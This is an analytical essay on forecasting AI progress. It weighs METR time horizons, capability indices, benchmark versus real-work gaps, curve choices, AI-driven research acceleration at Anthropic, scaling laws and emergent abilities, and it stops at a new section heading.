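Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's results are almost no help in judging whether AI will transform the economy. He objects that the tasks are artificial. A program has to be able to score them, which rules out most work that depends on taste or judgement. The agents don't have to cooperate or compete with anyone, they seldom have to conserve a scarce resource, and a single mistake seldom has severe consequences. He also objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people.

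METR agrees with Witkin about the tasks, and he took his list of differences from METR's own paper. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it. METR argues that the rate of growth is more reliable than the level. In other kinds of work, it found similar exponential trends but very different horizons.

METR thinks its human times are probably too long, because the people it hired didn't know the projects as well as a regular employee would. If every time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is also twice as long, and the doubling time stays the same. But the measured doubling time would be wrong if the error grew with task length. Suppose one-minute tasks are timed correctly but tasks timed at 16 hours really take four. The measured horizon would double about ten times over that range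 while the true horizon doubled about eight times, so the true doubling time would be a quarter longer than the measured one. The guessed times for the longest tasks could introduce this kind of error, because nobody knows whether they are off by the same factor as the measured times.

### Is half the time good enough?

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, written after METR tested Mythos Preview, Marcus objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar. He points out that METR has no results for 95% or 99% success, and that a high score on software tasks doesn't show that a model can do most other things people can do in 16 hours. He also denies that Mythos had exhausted METR's tasks, arguing that it would still fail many of them if METR required greater reliability.

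METR says it doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. With GPT-5's slope, the formula gives a 99% horizon of roughly half a minute, about eight doublings below the 50% horizon. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, but it has only measured this up to 80%.

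Reliability matters less when failures are easy to recognise. If an agent had an independent 50% chance of success on each attempt, it would succeed at least once in four attempts 94% of the time, and a mathematician with a proof checker could discard the failures. But GPT-5 failed every time at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, and further attempts at those would probably have failed too. An agent that moves money or deletes files may not get a second attempt. Marcus is therefore right that a 50% horizon can't show whether a company could leave an agent unsupervised, although it can show that a new model is better than an old one.

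### Combining benchmarks into one index

The capability index is less dependent on METR's tasks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which funded the work. They give each model m an ability, C, and each benchmark b a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The model's expected score is:

score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

A model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise with ability. A benchmark with questions of similar difficulty has a steep slope, because a model that can answer one can probably answer most of the others.

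The formula lets us compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose two benchmarks each have a slope of 1. On the easier one, model A scores 50% and model B scores 73%, which puts B one unit above A. On the harder one, B scores 50% and model C scores 73%, so C is one unit above B. C is then two units above A, and we would expect C to score 88% on the easier benchmark.

Nobody knows the slopes or difficulties in advance, so Ho and colleagues estimated them together with the models' abilities, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A computer program adjusted all these values until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. The team left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because they provided too few links to the rest of the data.

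The scores alone don't determine the scale. The predictions would stay the same if five were added to every ability and difficulty, or if every ability and difficulty were doubled and every slope halved. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. Zero is an arbitrary point, as on the Celsius scale, so a model with an ability of 2 is not twice as capable as one with 1.

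### What 0.55 units a year means

Ho and colleagues found that the best models' ability rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That is close to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at 2.09, and GPT-5, at 2.65. A steady rise in ability can look slow on one benchmark and sudden on another, depending on the benchmark's slope. A year's progress would raise a score from 50% to 63% on a benchmark with a slope of 1, and from 50% to 90% on one with a slope of 4.

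The method doesn't use the models' release dates or the computing power used to train them. When researchers plot ability against time, the roughly straight line that appears therefore comes from the benchmark scores and the shape of the formula, not from a prior assumption that the trend is linear.

To express the index in more familiar terms, the team compared it with METR's time horizons and found this relationship, in minutes:

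time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The time horizon estimated from ability is about three hours for GPT-5, compared with METR's figure of two hours and 17 minutes. A yearly increase of 0.55 units in ability multiplies the time horizon by 7.6, which implies a doubling time of about four months, although the paper's main text says around five. Ability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The fit is close, but newer models do better on both measures, and any two quantities that rise steadily over the same years will be closely correlated.

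The Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's regularly updated version of the index, uses a different scale and has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The writer Ramez Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the two rates imply doubling times of 4.3 and 3.7 months, close to METR's. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rule of thumb comes from models that METR tested.

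A single number also hides differences between models. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than their estimated ability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the reverse. The difficulty of new benchmarks is especially uncertain because, when almost every model scores near zero, the benchmark could be slightly or far beyond their ability. The team thinks its method tends to overestimate the difficulty of these benchmarks.

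### How much evidence is there?

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined whether public records could support the forecasts based on them. He had set out to forecast AI milestones from the computing power that developers use for training. Of the 62 AI systems he collected data on up to 12 August 2026, only seven had both an estimate of training computation and a METR time horizon. Developers had published too little about 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every one from 2026, for anyone to estimate the computation. For the 35 open-weight systems, which anyone can download, he had estimates of computation but no time horizons.

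Of the 71 measurements in Costa's records, 52 came from METR. By a standard index of concentration, this is about as diverse as having 1.85 equally large sources. If METR's tasks favour some kind of model, that bias will affect all 52 measurements, and having so many won't reduce it.

Costa also compared the time horizons of seven models on METR's task sets from 2025 and January 2026. If one model's horizon was twice as long as another's on the old set, it was about 2.3 times as long on the new one. The models were the same, so the change came from the measurement. That change alone would shorten a doubling time of 165 days to 137, most of the way to METR's revised figure of 131. With only seven models, the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice as large. Costa estimates that researchers would need about 31 models tested on both sets to detect a 10% distortion reliably.

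The November revision could have the same problem. METR's new estimate of 3.6 months is shorter than the 4.3 months it measured on the January tasks, but the new tasks may explain some of the difference.

Costa's sample of AI systems is incomplete, and he chose it with his original forecast in mind. The missing data on computation make it much harder to predict what a larger training run would achieve. They matter less for extending a trend by date, which requires only release dates and time horizons, and 26 of Costa's systems have both. Costa doesn't blame METR for producing most of the data, and he credits its openness about errors and changes for making the audit possible. METR's large share of the data is still a reason for other organisations to measure the same models independently. The capability index helps because it draws on many benchmarks, but most of those also use questions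 whose answers a program can check.

### Comparing benchmarks with real work

AI companies can see how their own staff use AI agents. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported how often agents completed research tasks without help. The company estimated how long each task would have taken a person.

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
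| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. They managed 69% on communication tasks and 58% on analysis, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Fortune (2026) reported that in OpenAI's earlier data, from September, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to intervene at least once.

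Naam argues that such figures show how misleading the benchmarks are. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. The horizons he derives from the capability index are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google figure. METR had expected some gap, because a specialist who knows a project can be up to ten times as fast as the people it timed. Even a tenfold adjustment would leave the index-based horizon more than three times as long as the OpenAI figure.

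Naam also says the gap is widening. We can check this roughly by fitting METR's curve to the four percentages in the table, using the midpoint of each range of task lengths on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours). The 50% horizon rises from about 51 minutes in March to 133 minutes in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, doubling about every 19 months. OpenAI's agents became much better at tasks that take hours but, by this estimate, only slightly more reliable at short ones.

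At 80% success, agents' performance on real work lags far behind their performance on benchmarks, but at 50% it has improved almost as fast. The 80% figure is sensitive to small changes in the data because it depends on extending a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of several minutes. If agents had completed 31% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper and the 80% horizon would double to 32 minutes, while the 50% horizon would change by only ten minutes.

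OpenAI's data have another weakness. The company warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the agents improved. If they gave agents only easy tasks in March and added harder ones by October, the agents improved more than the percentages show. A benchmark avoids this problem because its tasks stay the same, but those tasks may not be ones that people need done.

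Other tests of real work also show a gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that led Epoch AI's capability index, met the standard the organisation expects of its employees.

### What time horizons and the index can settle

Time horizons and the capability index both support the claim that AI systems are improving exponentially at tasks with checkable answers, and Epoch AI found that growth in both had recently accelerated. If the two measures diverged, researchers could suspect that developers had concentrated on software and neglected other abilities. Neither measure can show how much useful work an AI system can do in an ordinary job, because neither includes enough of that work.

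If the gap between benchmarks and real work stays at 33-fold, and the doubling time is four months, AI would reach any given horizon on real work about five doublings, or 20 months, after reaching it on benchmarks. Planners could allow for a constant delay. But if reliability on real work grows much more slowly than benchmark performance, the delay will lengthen every year, and benchmark trends will become a worse guide to what companies can hand over to AI. Seven months of data from one company aren't enough to tell whether the gap is constant or growing.

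Researchers could learn more by keeping a realistic task fixed and changing only the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small trial in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or a newer Anthropic model, Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. This design avoids the main doubt about OpenAI's figures, because participants could not give the newer model an easier task. However, METR tested only one task, and its result could be measured simply by timing the program.

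## Which curve fits, and what can bend it

Forecasters who agree on every measurement can still disagree about the future, because they must also choose which curve to extend. Most reasonable curves give similar forecasts for the next few months, but a few years out, the choice of curve usually matters more than any single measurement.

### Three curves through the same points

On an exponential curve, the doubling time stays constant. An S-curve looks almost exponential at first, then slows after an inflection point and levels off at a ceiling. On a faster-than-exponential curve, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

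Suppose AI systems can complete one-hour tasks, and this length doubles about every four months at first. The table shows how the length would change under one curve of each kind.

| Time from now | S-curve with a ceiling of 100 hours | Exponential | Each doubling 10% quicker than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 7.5 hours | 8 hours | 10.4 hours |
| 20 months | 24 hours | 32 hours | 96 hours |
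| 36 months | 84 hours | 512 hours | 3.8 million hours |

After a year, these curves differ by far less than the width of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, so its measurements could not show which one fits. After three years, the highest figure is about 45,000 times the lowest and equals nearly 2,000 years of full-time work, so the formula probably no longer describes anything real.

Accelerating growth can look steady on a chart. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* plots the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, on a logarithmic chart, where exponential growth appears as a straight line. The line looks fairly straight, even though revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold annual rate in the first part of 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As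 Anthropic's share rises, the total grows faster even if neither company's growth rate increases. This kind of acceleration ends once Anthropic makes up most of the total.

Even if the trend is exponential, projections depend heavily on the doubling time. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. If the horizon doubled every seven months, it would reach about 424 hours three years later, or ten and a half working weeks. If it doubled every four months, it would reach 6,144 hours, or about three working years, which is 14.5 times as long.

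METR's uncertainty about the starting point is nearly as large, since the top of its interval is 12.5 times the bottom. That ratio stays the same over time, but the gap between the two projections grows to 210-fold after six years.

### Testing curves on later data

In April, Epoch AI tested eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. It fitted each curve to the early results on a measure of capability and compared the curve's predictions with the results from the next six months. Then it added one more result to the early data and repeated the process. This exposes curves that fit old results closely but predict new ones poorly.

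On three of the four measures Epoch AI used (its own capability index, METR's 50% time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks), accelerating curves predicted later results better than a single straight line did. The best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Epoch AI got similar results whether it included only record-setting models or all the main releases from three large developers.

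Epoch AI put time horizons on a logarithmic scale, where a straight line means exponential growth in task length, so the pair of lines describes a single change from one exponential to a faster one. Several curves that keep accelerating also predicted the results well, and the team could not determine the exact growth rate. Over six months, a single change of pace and continuing acceleration look much the same, but they lead to very different projections for 2029. No one could have drawn the second line before several reasoning models existed, so its good score doesn't mean that this method would predict the next change of pace.

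On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single straight line fit best. This test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained their models for these conditions. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change in the trend. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, which helps train the models. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

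Part of the acceleration in time horizons may also come from measuring difficulty in hours of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

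The best models had horizons of roughly four minutes in March 2024 and more than two hours by August 2025, so they crossed this easy stretch when growth seemed to speed up. The unit can't explain why horizons kept growing quickly afterwards, or why the mathematics index, which doesn't use human working time, also accelerated.

### The case for an S-curve

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data may support a plateau just as well as an exponential. In February they fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and found an inflection point that had already passed, on 6 June 2025. METR had also tried an S-curve, but its inflection point was far in the future.

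Some of the difference probably comes from how the two teams measured errors. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so a 20% error counts equally for an old model and a new one. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself and squared the errors, so a 20% error on a two-hour horizon counts 3,600 times as much as one on a two-minute horizon. As a result, the last few models largely determine their curve.

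The simple S-curve soon failed. An S-curve of this type levels off at twice its height at the inflection point, which came two months before GPT-5's release. GPT-5 had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, so if the curve passes close to GPT-5, its ceiling is below about four and a half hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, was four hours and 49 minutes, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR's estimate for Mythos Preview is less comparable because METR had changed its tasks by then, but even the lower end of its interval was well above the ceiling.

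Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model with two components:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Here "base" is the ability a model has without reasoning, and "reasoning" is zero for models that lack it. Each follows its own S-curve, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. The team multiplied the components because reasoning is worth more in a model that is already strong. In their fit, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. Total capability would then level off unless someone made another breakthrough as big as reasoning.

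This model gives almost the same projections as METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, so only later results can distinguish them. Those results show no plateau so far. METR's November measurements put recent models' time horizons at about a working week. If horizons had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's level, they would have reached only about ten hours by then. Both the S-curves and the original exponential were too low. The evidence against a plateau covers only a few months and comes from a new set of tasks.

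The idea behind the two-part model doesn't depend on those dates. Ge and colleagues proved that when k evenly spaced S-curves multiply together, the total grows like e^(kx) while every component is still growing, where x is time. The growth rate falls by about one each time a component levels off, and the total levels off after the last one does. Developers can therefore keep up exponential growth only by finding new components to improve. Ge and colleagues conceded that their model had more parameters than METR's and that they had tested it only on the data they used to fit it. They offered it as a plausible alternative and did not claim to have refuted exponential growth.

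*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, gives a more specific reason to expect a slowdown. Developers had recently begun to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. If this uses 1% of a company's computing power, the company can increase it tenfold without buying more chips, but it can do that only a few times. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 and return to a seven-month doubling time. METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months shows no such slowdown yet. Two years of doubling every three and a half months would make horizons about ten times as long as on the old trend, and they would stay ahead of it even after growth slowed.

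The shape of the curve also depends on the success rate plotted. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, barely longer than GPT-5's, although its 50% horizon was more than twice GPT-5's. Anyone who followed only the 80% horizon in late 2025 would have suspected a plateau, until Mythos Preview passed three hours on that measure the following spring.

### Projecting scores that can't exceed 100%

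Time horizons have no upper limit, but most benchmark scores do. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult math problems, the best score rose from 2% in late 2024 to 40% at the end of 2025. It would pass 100% in 2027 if it kept rising by 38 percentage points a year, and 300% by September 2026 if it kept growing 20-fold a year.

Log-odds avoid this problem because they have no upper or lower limit, and equal steps in log-odds produce smaller gains in percentage points as the score approaches 100%. The formula behind the capability index also gives a theoretical reason to expect a straight line, because in it the log-odds of a score rise steadily whenever ability does.

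A score of 2% has log-odds of ln(0.02/0.98), or −3.89, and 40% has log-odds of −0.41, so the best score gained about 3.49 in a year. At that rate, it should have gained another 2.47 by mid-September 2026, eight and a half months later, and reached 2.06. The function σ from METR's formula converts this to a score of just under 90%, compared with the actual result of 94%.

That prediction is very good, but it depends on the starting point. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, scored 24%, which has log-odds of −1.15. A line from that score to 40% rises by only 0.75 in a year and reaches about 53% in September 2026. A forecaster who used this slightly later baseline would have been 41 points too low instead of nearly right.

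One could argue for either baseline. OpenAI announced o3's score in December but didn't release the model until April 2025, so a forecaster who counted only released models could reasonably have left it out. But the release date doesn't settle the choice, because keeping the 24% and dating it to April raises the projection only to about 58%. A least-squares line through all three scores, with both early scores placed a year before the 40%, gives about 75%. People who know the outcome can easily pick the baseline that would have worked, so a fair test requires forecasters to choose it in advance.

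The last few percentage points matter because a model that scores 90% fails one problem in ten, while one that scores 94% fails about one in 17. On the log-odds scale, the leading models improved faster after the end of 2025 than they had in the previous year.

The method needs adjusting when the true limits aren't 0% and 100%. If a test has four options per question, guessing earns 25%, so a model with 40% has covered only a fifth of the distance to a perfect score. Faulty questions can also make 100% unreachable. In its analysis of WeirdML, Epoch AI rescaled the scores to allow for both problems before fitting a curve. Once a benchmark is near its limit, the log-odds line can predict only the remaining rise to 100%, which is little help to a planner trying to judge what AI will do next.

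### When AI speeds up AI research

Extending a curve means assuming that whatever drives progress will keep working as it has. This could change if AI systems do more of the research that improves them. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes economic models in which such automation compresses many years of progress into months, and it reports significant disagreement among researchers.

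A simple equation captures the main dispute. Let A be the level of AI technology:

growth rate of A = k × A^(a − b)

The constant k sets the initial pace. The exponent a describes how strongly better AI increases effective research, and b describes how much harder further improvements become as researchers use up the easy ones. If a equals b, the two effects cancel and growth stays exponential. If a is larger, the growth rate rises over time, and if b is larger, it falls.

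Each time A doubles, the next doubling takes 2^(b − a) times as long. Each doubling therefore takes about 10% less time than the last if a exceeds b by 0.15, and about 30% more if b exceeds a by 0.38. The OECD assumed these same rates for its accelerating and slowing scenarios, so the two scenarios differ by only about half a unit in a − b. Nobody has measured either exponent well enough to rule out one of the scenarios.

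Neither exponent has to stay constant. Suppose AI makes 80% of research work ten times as fast, while the other 20%, such as waiting for experiments to run, takes as long as before. Research then takes 0.2 + 0.8/10, or 28%, of the original time, which makes it about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, research would be only five times as fast. As AI takes over more of the work, *a* falls towards zero unless companies also speed up the part that remains, for example by buying more chips, which they can afford if better AI earns more revenue.

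A large productivity gain in one kind of work doesn't translate directly into faster AI progress. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents had more than doubled the output of a researcher there. The calculation assumes the new code is as good as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion. Even if researchers produce twice as much, models may not improve twice as fast, because training them takes computing power as well as ideas.

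### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Few outsiders can observe this feedback loop, because most of the relevant data is confidential. METR staff examined it at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and headcount, and the company's forecasts for a future model, and they held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

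METR's main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). A steady rise in the index corresponds to exponential growth in task length, so the same speedup would shorten a seven-month doubling time to 3.7 months.

The interval covers only statistical error. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR made other reasonable analytical choices. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. To explain that gap, METR suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. METR's overall judgement,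 a rough doubling with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, also draws on evidence it could not publish.

METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training computation. According to Bot Mutiny, it guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up by October, perhaps about 80%. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, for example, AI would have added 0.8 and other causes 0.2. METR thought that those other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

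Human researchers still directed the work and mostly used AI as an assistant. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls and interviews, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Progress only doubled, so either the staff overestimated the benefit or other parts of the process held them back. Both are plausible, and the experienced programmers in the study described earlier also overestimated how much AI helped them.

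Anthropic had the right to delete any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of METR's best evidence. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, defended the deletions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make the work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That risk is real, but the deletions also mean that the public has to take the estimate of AI's share largely on trust. METR acknowledged that it was asking for more trust than it would like.

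METR was willing to contradict its host, Anthropic, which gives some reason to trust it. In a second document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also wrote that Anthropic's public report "overall understates" the acceleration under way at the time.

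### Did AI cause the speed-up?

*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) offers a different explanation for the same index scores. It redraws METR's chart and suggests that Anthropic's models made a single large jump with the arrival of Mythos, then improved about 1.63 times as fast as before. This fits the points quite well and leaves less acceleration to attribute to AI assistance. Anthropic attributed the jump itself to human researchers. In a passage quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the company said it had interviewed the people involved and that the AI models available at the time had given them no significant help, but that it could not publish the details.

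A one-time jump doesn't fit the data once unreleased models are included, because Anthropic's later internal models kept improving faster than the old trend. On public models only, thezvi concedes, one could argue for a jump at Mythos with no other change of pace.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a blogger's page of running comments, raises a harder problem. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. AI agents were too weak then to be the cause, and nobody suggested that they were. Anthropic's models did not speed up in 2024 but did so by a similar amount in late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, and Anthropic may only have been getting the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did.

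This would also help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers, who would have made the change earlier. METR listed an unusually slow start at Anthropic among the reasons its estimate might be too high. But the interviews, internal surveys and deleted evidence together persuaded most of the METR team that AI was now the main cause. Outsiders can't weigh that evidence against nostalgebraist's argument.

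The two explanations predict different trends. If Anthropic was catching up, its index scores should keep rising at about the new rate, roughly 29 points a year on dprkay's reading of the chart, or slow down as reinforcement learning becomes a large part of its computing costs. If AI is speeding up its own development and a exceeds b, the rate should keep increasing. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but its view had changed several times as it received more data, and it was not confident in its conclusion.

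## Why steady trends do not reveal which abilities come next

A forecaster who knew exactly how fast Anthropic's index scores would rise next year still couldn't predict which new abilities its models would have. Developers can't predict new abilities from pretraining loss either, though it is the measure they rely on most when planning a large training run. In November 2026 OpenAI published its loss figures back to GPT-3.5, so outsiders can now compare them with the abilities the models turned out to have.

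### Loss and scaling laws

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the scoring with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". After doing this for all n tokens in a test text, the tester averages the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities:

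L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n

L is the loss, also called log-perplexity, and p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. The loss would be 0.69 if the model gave each of those tokens 50%, and zero if it gave each of them 100%.

Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss falls along a power law as developers add computation, data or parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Some of these trends held over more than seven powers of ten. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues added a floor in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). For models that balance size and data well, their law reduces to:

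L = E + A/C^α

C is the computation used in training. E is the floor, the loss that would remain however much computation a developer used, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. A sets how far above the floor a model starts, and α sets how quickly extra computation closes the distance. Hoffmann and colleagues' results imply an α of about 0.15, so ten times the computation cuts the distance to the floor by about 29%. Three tenfold increases would take a model from 0.40 above the floor to 0.28, then 0.20, then 0.14. Each increase lowers the loss by less than the one before, so if computation grows at a steady rate, the fall in loss should slow.

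These laws work well for the quantity they describe. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that shortly after training began, the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. The company also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems. On another test, which asks whether a bet was wise given its odds, regardless of how it turned out, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

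### An average over every token

Most tokens in a text are routine, and a few determine whether the reasoning is correct. Suppose one token in every thousand is decisive in this way, and a new model gives the correct one a 50% chance where the old model gave it 1%. The average loss would fall by only ln(50)/1,000, or about 0.004. A model that became very slightly better at guessing punctuation and variable names could have the same drop in loss without gaining any new ability, so the average doesn't show which of the two happened.

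Further training after pretraining can also add abilities that pretraining loss does not measure. For example, Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. If these scores are from the Epoch Capabilities Index, as their size suggests, the gap equals about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate.

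In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) therefore makes a limited claim for loss, a measure he helped establish. Kaplan, now chief science officer at Anthropic, writes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and notes that it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

Benchmark scores have a related weakness. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points to a chart of older tests. Someone in 2013 might have used it to project speech recognition scores for 2015 quite well, but they could not have predicted from the speech recognition curve that reading comprehension scores would start to rise rapidly after 2016.

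### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether new abilities really appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. The team collected dozens of such cases. In one, successively larger GPT-3 models scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until training computation reached about 2 × 10²² operations, after which accuracy rose sharply.

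Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring created most of the jumps. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One gave credit only if the whole answer matched exactly, and the other only if the model ranked the right option first. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, the improvement became gradual. They also produced apparent jumps in image-processing models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

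A simple calculation reproduces the effect. If a model must get all ten steps of a task right and has the same chance of success at each step, its chance of completing the task is the chance for one step raised to the tenth power. The last column gives the chance for a task of 50 steps.

| Success at each step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 50-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.001% |
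| 85% | 20% | 0.03% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |

When a model's success rate at each step rises modestly, from 80% to 95%, the model goes from usually failing the ten-step task to usually succeeding. For most of that time, it would still have failed almost every attempt at the 50-step task. At 80% per step, it would need about 70,000 attempts on average to succeed once, so an ordinary test would have recorded a score of zero and given no sign that the model was improving at each step.

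All-or-nothing scoring explains many jumps, but knowing this gives forecasters only limited help. They can see the improvement coming if they already have the task, know its steps and can score each step separately. For an unsolved mathematical problem, nobody knows the steps, and one false step invalidates a proof. All-or-nothing scoring is therefore the right way to score it, and the jump matters in practice even if the underlying skill improved gradually.

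Later work supported part of the original claim. Du, Zeng and colleagues found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that models scored no better than chance on several tests until their pretraining loss fell below a certain level, and then improved. The threshold remained when they used gradual scoring rules. But they located it by testing models on both sides of it, so the same method can't locate the threshold for an ability that no model yet has.

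*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) found that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model assigns to the wrong answers as well as the right one. If a model's probability for the right answer rises from 20% to 30% while its probability for a wrong answer rises from 15% to 35%, the model now gets the question wrong.

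Snell and colleagues had more success in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). They trained small models directly on a task, which made the ability appear earlier, and used the results to predict when it would appear without that training. In the best cases, they could make predictions for models trained with four times as much computation. This gives useful warning, but only for tasks that someone has thought to test.

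### What OpenAI's loss record shows

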